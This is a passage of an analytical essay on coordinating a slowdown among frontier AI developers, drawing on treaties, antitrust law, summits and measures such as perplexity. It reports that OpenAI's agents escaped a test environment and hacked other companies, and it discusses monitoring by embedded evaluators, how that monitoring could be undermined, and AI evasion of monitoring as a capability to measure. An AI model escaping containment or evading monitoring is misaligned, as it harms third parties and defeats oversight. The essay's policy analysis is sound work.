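Critics suspect that AI companies support regulation to shape it, a problem economists call regulatory capture. When Amodei proposed in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. A large company can afford audits and licences that might keep a smaller rival out.

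Other critics fear that companies will use their influence to get weak rules. The Washington Examiner reported that opponents of the June federal draft called it a "giveaway to the AI industry and a handful of trillion-dollar companies" because it would have blocked state laws. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) similarly claimed that a draft Anthropic had been circulating in Congress put the company's business interests first and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was.

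TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) highlighted the draft's threshold for blocking a model, which is more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The original FRONTIER Act used the same figures to define catastrophic risk, so the threshold alone doesn't show that Anthropic was seeking special treatment.

Supporters of regulation reply that capture is a reason to take rule-making away from the companies. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards, with mandatory, independent audits. The original FRONTIER Act barred a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and put its heaviest requirements on the largest companies. In his June essay, Amodei proposes limiting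 the power to block models to four kinds of risk and adding protections against political favouritism.

These safeguards address much of the worry about small rivals, but less of the worry about rivalry among the five largest developers, because private lobbying over the criterion could still move the burden from A to B. Independent auditors could then apply the criterion honestly and name the developer that had lobbied less successfully. Publishing the companies' submissions and settling the criterion early would help. A company's support for a rule is also more credible if the rule would probably make that company hold back first.

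## When a summit or treaty names them

A regulator in country X cannot order developer D to hold back, because D is in country Y. Only an agreement between the two countries can cover all five developers in the running example. A summit usually has no way to punish a country that breaks its word, but it can still announce who will hold back, let the countries bargain over the choice, and arrange payment for whoever accepts.

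### What a summit can offer without enforcement

A public announcement may be enough to make a named developer comply, as with a regulator's order that carries no penalty. Persuading that developer to take part is harder. With k = 1, developer A expects 6 without an agreement and also gets 6 if the summit names it, so it gains nothing by taking part. With k = 2, each developer expects only about 3.9 without an agreement, so even the two that are named gain by accepting one.

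Payments can give A a share of the gain when k = 1. If each of the other four pays A 0.8, all five end up with 9.2, the same as each would expect before an even lottery. If holding back costs A 12 instead of 4, A would be left with −2 without payment, so it will obey only if the others pay it more than 2 in total.

Any one of the payers could pay A slightly more than 2 and still keep nearly 8, so each would rather another paid, which is the volunteer's dilemma again. A summit can avoid this by fixing each payer's share and making the deal depend on all of them signing. It also has to settle when A gets the money. If the others pay in advance, A can keep the money and race, and if they promise to pay afterwards, they can refuse. The payers could instead deposit the money with a third party, which would release it in instalments for as long as A held back.

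Three treaties show how governments have handled these problems when they asked more restraint of some countries than of others.

| Treaty | Who accepted the tighter limits | What they got in return | Notice needed to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Japan, France and Italy | Limits on the two largest fleets and, for Japan, a ban on new bases in much of the western Pacific | Two years, ending no earlier than 31 December 1936 |
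| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Members that had not tested a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 | Access to civil nuclear technology, and a promise of disarmament talks | Three months |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Listed developed countries | The right to meet part of their limits by buying credits | One year |

### Fleets in a fixed ratio

When the Washington conference opened in November 1921, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships they could hardly afford. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, began by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in service or under construction. He then listed the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped. The final treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

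Hughes based the ratio on the existing fleets, which avoided an argument about what each country deserved. Japan's navy wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, accepted because he thought the United States would win a naval arms race. American codebreakers had read telegrams showing that Japan would settle for 60%, so Hughes had little reason to offer more.

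The governments scrapped the ships, and the limits on capital ships largely held. Battleships take years to build in shipyards that other countries can watch, so the treaty needed no inspectors. But it did not limit the number of cruisers, and the navies competed in those instead. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruisers too and gave Japan a better ratio in some classes.

Many Japanese officers still regarded any ratio below parity as a humiliation. Japan's earlier leaders had accepted a 60% share because they preferred it to an open race, but the officers who controlled naval policy by 1934 preferred the race. Japan gave notice that December that it would leave the treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936.

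### A cut-off date for nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

No country could escape the tighter limits of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by hurrying to test a weapon, because the cut-off date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature. India tested in 1974 and still cannot join as a nuclear-weapon state. An AI treaty that exempted every developer that reached some level of capability by a future date would start a rush to reach that level.

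The compensation has caused trouble. Civil nuclear technology can also be used in a weapons programme. For example, India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The promise of disarmament talks has no timetable, and many members think the five have not kept it. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

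About 190 countries belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. South Africa dismantled its six weapons and joined in 1991.

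The treaty deserves only part of the credit, because American and Soviet protection also gave many countries less reason to build a bomb. But many of the rest wanted a bomb mainly if a neighbour had one, and inspections gave them the kind of assurance that players need in a stag hunt. The treaty is more stable than its unequal terms suggest because most members care more about what their neighbours do than about the privileges of the five.

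### Kyoto's list of developed countries

The Kyoto Protocol used a 1992 list of industrialised countries and former communist economies to decide which countries had to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. It set limits for 38 countries and the European Community for 2008 to 2012, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels, and none for developing countries. The parties could add a country only with its written consent, so China still had no limit after it became the largest emitter in about 2006.

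The list kept the United States, the protocol's most important prospective member, from joining. In July 1997, before negotiators had finished the text, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that limited developed countries without also requiring new commitments from developing ones. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

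Canada left in 2012, when its emissions were far above its limit. The penalty for exceeding a limit was a tighter limit in the next period, which had no effect on a country that would not take part.

The 36 countries that stayed in the treaty throughout the first period all met their limits, nine of them by buying credits. However, much of the reduction came from the collapse of Eastern European industry after 1990. In 2012 the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about 50% higher than in 1990. In terms of the running example, the list named too few players to meet the threshold, and the two largest emitters were among those still racing.

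Naming worked better inside the European Union. Its 15 members took on a joint emissions limit of 8% below 1990 levels and then divided it among themselves, with Germany accepting a cut of 21% while Portugal could emit 27% more. They could do this because they could trade concessions on other issues and because EU law made the shares binding. Globally, countries moved away from naming, and under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each one chooses its own contribution.

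### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. They met after industry leaders suggested that developers should slow down or risk losing control, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

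Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control and audit that the accord asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
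2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. It leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

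The same four layers apply to every signatory, whether it is ahead or behind. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to the opposite of designating who yields. None of the layers sets a pace or makes one company wait for another, so five developers could each have an auditor and a board committee and still race.

The accord may not have changed much, even as a common minimum. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

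Still, if a later agreement required a company to stop a training run, an outside evaluator already working with that company could help confirm that it had stopped. Amodei, one of the signatories, told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg, another signatory, used the same word and called it an accord "that the whole industry could come to" (The Hitavada, 2026, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*). But all six companies are American, so the accord does nothing to restrain a developer in China.

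### International AI summits

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England.

| Summit | Main result | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety commitments by developers | 16 companies at first, including one from China |
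| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration on spreading AI's benefits, with voluntary work on safety | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China |

None of these texts designated a particular country or company to go more slowly than the rest. The Seoul commitments came closest. Each company promised to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. If all the companies used the same levels, the leader would tend to be the one that had to yield, as it would if every developer adopted OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But each company sets its own levels, so a careful company could commit itself to stopping while a careless one in the same position carried on.

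### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have dealt with each other separately. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi Jinping made a return visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists what the two sides agreed to, including an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither item limits what AI either country may develop.

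Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A quick warning could keep one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. The channel could also carry news that a developer had stopped, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster news of a stop usually shortens the race. But the receiving government would still need a way to check the message.

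Before the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports this and adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead.

The Shenzhen meeting produced the nearest thing to a shared limit. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that both presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work. The rule is the same for both countries, and it concerns how they use AI rather than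 how fast they develop it.

The United States is meanwhile trying to slow China without its agreement. It limits the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy, and in November it restricted their use of chips in overseas data centres. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the chips they could still get, because China was trying to build its own. The controls may leave China further behind, but they aren't a designation in the sense used here. China has not accepted the role and receives nothing for it, so it has good reason to escape it.

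### What naming a country would take

A summit names countries, not the developers who do the work. In the running example, A, B, C and E are in country X and only D is in country Y. Suppose two developers must hold back. If the summit names Y, only one does. If it names X and X stops all its developers, four hold back, which wastes 8. The summit would do better to ask X for two and let X decide which, as the European Union did when it divided its joint limit among its members. X would then need a domestic law that let it give different orders to different developers.

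The agreement would also need a measure that both countries could check. The naval powers could count one another's battleships. Large data centres are visible too, and inspectors could record the chips in them, but it is harder to see what the chips are doing. A limit on chips alone could fail, as the limit on battleships did, if developers switched to methods that needed fewer chips.

Compensating China is awkward because the advanced chips it most obviously wants from the United States would help it race. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same weakness. The United States could supply chips only to data centres that accepted inspection, or offer something unrelated to AI, such as lower tariffs. Tariff cuts are suitable for granting in stages because they are easy to reverse if a country breaks its promise.

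Finally, the named country's own politicians must accept the role. A US president needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, and the Kyoto vote shows how the Senate may react if a treaty sets no limits for a rival. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president can abandon it just as easily.

### Whether China or the United States would accept

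China's public position is the more favourable. In September Xi said the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, according to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control. China could also reason as Katō did in 1921 and prefer a guaranteed second place to a race it expected to lose.

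But Chinese leaders may not expect to lose, and they would probably see a lower limit for China as an attempt to hold the country back. The two governments also distrust each other. Before the May summit, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Restraint by China alone might not achieve much either, since a pause by a country far behind removes almost none of the risk in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

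Restraint by the United States would be worth far more if the country had a large lead. Hughes also showed that a strong country can start a negotiation by offering the largest sacrifice itself. There is some public pressure for a deal. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe a new campaign, Team Human, that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

The present US government is against it. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" that would stifle AI, according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Bessent argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for US companies to keep their lead, and some in the industry argue that the size of that lead limits how far they can slow down. So the US is less willing than China to hold back, even though its restraint would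 probably matter more.

Neither country is likely to agree soon to hold back while the other races. A common ceiling on capability has a better chance. Like the speed limit Amodei proposes, it would first restrain the leader, the United States. China would give up nothing at the start, and the United States would know that China could not legally overtake it. The difficulty would come as China caught up, when American negotiators would probably want a lower ceiling for China than for the United States. They would then have to persuade China to accept a ratio, as Hughes did with Japan.

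## When developers or an industry body name them

Governments may take years to agree on who should hold back, so the developers could try to settle it among themselves. Small groups in laboratory experiments have done this very well. Companies have done it too, but usually to raise prices, so competition law now makes it risky for rivals to agree on who will slow down.

### Groups that named their own contributors

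*The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, 1983) describes the experiment closest to the developers' task. Each member of a seven-person group had $5 to keep or give up. If enough members gave up their money (three in some groups, five in others), all seven got $10, including those who had kept theirs. If too few did, those who had contributed lost their $5.

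This is many-player chicken with a higher cost than in the running example, because contributing is worthwhile only for a member with at least a 50% chance of being pivotal. If all the members contribute with the same probability, that chance never exceeds about 33% at either threshold, so nobody contributes in the only symmetric equilibrium.

Groups that could not talk did better than that, but 35% of them still had too few contributors. Slightly over half of the successful groups had more than they needed, so fewer than a third of the silent groups got the number exactly right. Groups that could talk always succeeded, with almost no waste. They worked out how many contributors they needed and then chose them, usually by asking for volunteers or drawing lots.

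Van de Kragt and colleagues think this worked because the named members knew they were each pivotal and could expect the others in the same position to behave reasonably. Each member had to think that each of the others was at least 71% likely to contribute when three were named, and at least 84% likely when five were. Discussion seems to have created that much trust, and it also reduced the members' sense of risk.

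Developers would find this harder than the members in the experiment did. The experimenters told the members how many contributors they needed, everyone's cost was the same, and a mistake cost $5. Five developers would have to agree on k before they could agree on names, and each would know that a high estimate of k raised its own chance of being named.

### A schedule for losing bids

In the 1950s, General Electric, Westinghouse and other American makers of electrical equipment met secretly to designate which of them would bid lowest when public agencies bought equipment through sealed bids. For switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects power circuits, they used a schedule known as the "phase of the moon" system, which made a different company the low bidder about every two weeks. The schedule also set how much higher the others would bid, so that the bids looked independent.

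A company that was due to lose held back by bidding high. It gained nothing from that contract, which it could have won by bidding slightly lower, and complied only to protect its later turns and the high prices. In chicken, by contrast, a developer holds back on its turn because racing would leave it worse off. The scheme repeatedly collapsed into price wars, in which some equipment sold for around half its list price, and the managers repeatedly met to restart it.

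It ended after the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, complained in 1959 about identical bids. In 1961 a court fined 29 companies and sent seven managers to jail. Customers then sued for triple damages, which cost the companies far more than the fines.

The case shows that rivals can run a rotation without an outside designator. But if developers agreed that A would release no model this quarter and B none the next, their agreement would look much the same to a court. They would have to explain why it protected the public rather than cheating it, as the earlier one had.

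### Why competition law gets in the way

The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some agreements without considering any justification, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into that category because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

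Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the court rejected the argument.

The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others pause work on similar models. The table compares versions of that scheme with a legal requirement to stop, and the last column covers whether each could designate who holds back.

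| Arrangement | Legal risk, according to Felstead | Use as a designation |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low | A developer can name only itself |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor | More defensible than a formal agreement | The auditor's tests name a developer |
| The developers sign a pausing agreement | High | The agreement can name anyone |
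| A law requires developers to stop at a threshold | Largely gone | The threshold names whoever reaches it |

The terms that make a designation believable also strengthen the legal case against it. Before relying on A's restraint, the other four developers would want to know exactly what A had promised, how they could check it, and what would happen if A broke its word. Felstead points out that such commitments and checks help prove that an agreement exists. Compensation would add to the problem, because if the other four each paid A 0.8 to hold back, they would look like companies paying a competitor to stay out of the market.

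The EU's rules are at least as awkward. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required.

An agreement can be exempt from the EU ban if it promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. Developers could argue that their agreement meets that test because it improves safety. But the EU's top competition enforcer has argued that competition reduces the risk from AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

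### Guidance or an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

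Narrower proposals have had more support. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue for a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on AI security risks. Protection for shared security work might not cover an agreement that A will delay its next model.

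Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought that guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would help. Some suggested that the agencies tell companies, on request, whether a particular plan is lawful. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The agencies are already revising their 2000 general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

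Developers could therefore submit a lottery or schedule to the Justice Department before using it. In a favourable letter, the department would state how it intended to act, but customers could still sue.

### From a staff letter to a lawsuit

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

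A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He does not propose to stop training. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and have outsiders confirm it, in three steps:

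1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The other company leaders replied that day. As Berkowitz recounts, Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and in the evening Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman also promised to follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators, and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

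David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that refusing would show they were only seeking regulatory capture or trying to influence the election. The dare is partly reasonable, because a company that decides on its own to slow down runs little antitrust risk and, in the running example with k = 1, would avert the disaster. But Sacks was also promoting the argument that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. If that is right, two American companies that slowed down would lose their lead and might not make anyone safer.

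The executives had now done in public part of what the laboratory groups did in private. They had agreed that somebody should hold back, but had not said how many companies should, which ones, or for how long. Later in September, some of them signed the White House accord, which didn't name anyone either.

Even this limited exchange led to a lawsuit. On 18 September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, mostly through the statements of 12 September, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

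The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A court may well find that public agreement with an essay is not a contract to restrain trade. But a lawyer who has read the complaint would be reluctant to let an executive propose names.

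### A limit that names whoever reaches it first

In November, OpenAI proposed a way to pace development without choosing one company to yield. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked rival companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

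Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a large body of writing. Suppose a model reads N tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token that actually comes next a probability pᵢ. Then

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit is a lower bound.

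A common limit, like a speed limit set by law, in effect designates the first developer to reach it as the one who yields, though it may eventually stop more developers than necessary. Suppose developer A reaches the limit with developer B six months behind. If A waits there, it can lose its lead, but it won't fall behind B, because B must stop there too. A developer that pauses alone could be overtaken. The leader therefore gives up less under a common limit than if it were named outright, provided that the others keep to the limit.

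The choice of measure matters because it decides which developer stops first. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and carry out tasks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures in his reply. The last column is a score on an index of general capability.

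| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI made all four models, but suppose one developer had built o3 and another GPT-4.5. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would stop only GPT-4.5's developer, while a limit at a capability score of 145 would stop only o3's. Each would therefore have a reason to argue for the measure that let it continue.

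Kaplan also warns that developers could change the loss figure by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company calculates loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the companies' figures are falling, but not the figures themselves. Setting the same limit for every company would require a common test.

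Pachocki started with perplexity because it gives developers a number to compare. OpenAI published its own figures even though they would help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. He quotes an evaluator who thinks it is much better than computing power alone, since much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

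Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Ranking developers by who leads on most of the three measures can produce a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Separate limits avoid this because a developer stops when it reaches any one of them. The drawback is that three limits could stop three different developers when stopping one would have been enough.

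### The Frontier Model Forum as designator

The developers already have an industry body that could set a common test. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum develops safety practices, supports research, and helps its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

If five members of the forum decided by majority vote which of them should hold back, any three could agree to put the burden on one of the other two. The result would then depend on who had allies rather than on whose restraint would reduce the risk. The forum would do better to have members approve a rule or lottery in advance and let its staff apply it.

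A member named to yield could still resign, and the forum could do little about it. Its members also fund it, so its staff would be naming one of their own funders. Chinese developers and xAI were not among the six early members, so a designation could leave serious rivals free to race. And because competitors run the forum, any designation it made would raise the antitrust problem most directly. The forum is better suited to the technical job of agreeing on the text and code for measuring models, so that a regulator or auditor could apply the limit.

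### Evaluators as monitors

Somebody has to check that the named developers comply, whoever names them. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's first step could do this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has already had extensive access to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to admit evaluators from several organisations. They would monitor how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Monitoring computing power is the most useful of these for checking a pause, because a secret training run would still occupy many chips.

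Evaluators can also check a company without passing its secrets to rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say it had relied on evidence it could not show.

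That may be enough for a designation. B only needs to know whether A has stopped, not how A trains its models. But B would have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It should be easier to establish whether a training run has stopped than how much AI is accelerating research.

Evaluators with access to all five developers could work out which was ahead without showing any developer's figures to the others. But they would make poor designators on their own, because they have no authority to tell a company to stop.

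Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators can even be good monitors. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and threatens heavy fines. He expects evaluators who earn far less than Anthropic's employees to apply for jobs there, and evaluators who earn as much to depend on the company's funders. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

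Amodei agrees with part of this, since he calls on governments to require the same access at other leading companies. METR also told readers about the redactions, which a captured auditor would have had reason to play down. But Karpf is right that a company can withdraw access it granted voluntarily, and it is most likely to do so when evaluators are about to report something damaging.

How much it matters that A can dismiss the evaluators depends on the game. If A is pivotal and knows it, A wants to hold back anyway, and the evaluators only have to reassure the other developers. A contract could help here by requiring the evaluators to tell the others at once if A withdrew their access. If A would gain by racing in secret, a monitor that A can dismiss gives little protection, so the law has to require A to give the evaluators access.

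### How much time the lead over China buys

An agreement among American developers would leave Chinese developers free to race. Amodei accepts that this limits any slowdown. He writes that if US companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

Suppose the lead is six months and the US companies slow to half speed while their Chinese rivals continue at full speed. The rivals catch up after 12 months, during which the US companies make six months' progress, so the US companies gain six months for safety work. At three quarters of full speed, the lead lasts 24 months, but the gain is still six months. Whatever pace they choose, the US companies can't delay development by more than their lead without letting the rivals go ahead.

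This probably understates the time available, because rivals that learn from American models would also slow down. If half of their progress came from copying the US companies' latest work, the same lead would give the US companies 12 months. That is the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

Getting more time would require China to slow down too. Amodei suggests a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and argues that each side would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other. He also ranks it among the hardest agreements to reach. So for now, the developers can slow down together until their lead over China is gone, but they can't safely promise one another a longer slowdown.

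## Testing whether the arrangement will last

A shrinking lead over China is at least a visible deadline. Arrangements can also break down with less notice, so a designator should look for weak points before naming anyone. There are five to check, roughly in the order they are likely to appear:

1. The named developer thinks its burden is unfair.
2. The payments meant to compensate it fail or backfire.
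3. A newcomer raises the number of developers that must hold back.
4. Several developers renegotiate who yields.
5. The payoffs change until the game is no longer chicken.

### An unfair burden

In the running example, a named developer does best by complying, but it gets 6 while each racer gets 10. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, tested how often people accept the worse-paid role in such an arrangement. Their 288 subjects played in pairs with changing partners, and a pair earned money only if one player took the better-paid role and the other took the worse-paid one.

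In nine rounds, a computer picked one player at random for the better role and suggested that the other take the worse one. In another nine, it did so only if a randomly chosen member of the pair asked for a suggestion. Players could always ignore the suggestion.

| Better role pays | Worse role pays | Accepted the worse role | Accepted it when one of the pair had asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 84% | 95% |
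| 13 | 7 | 79% | 98% |
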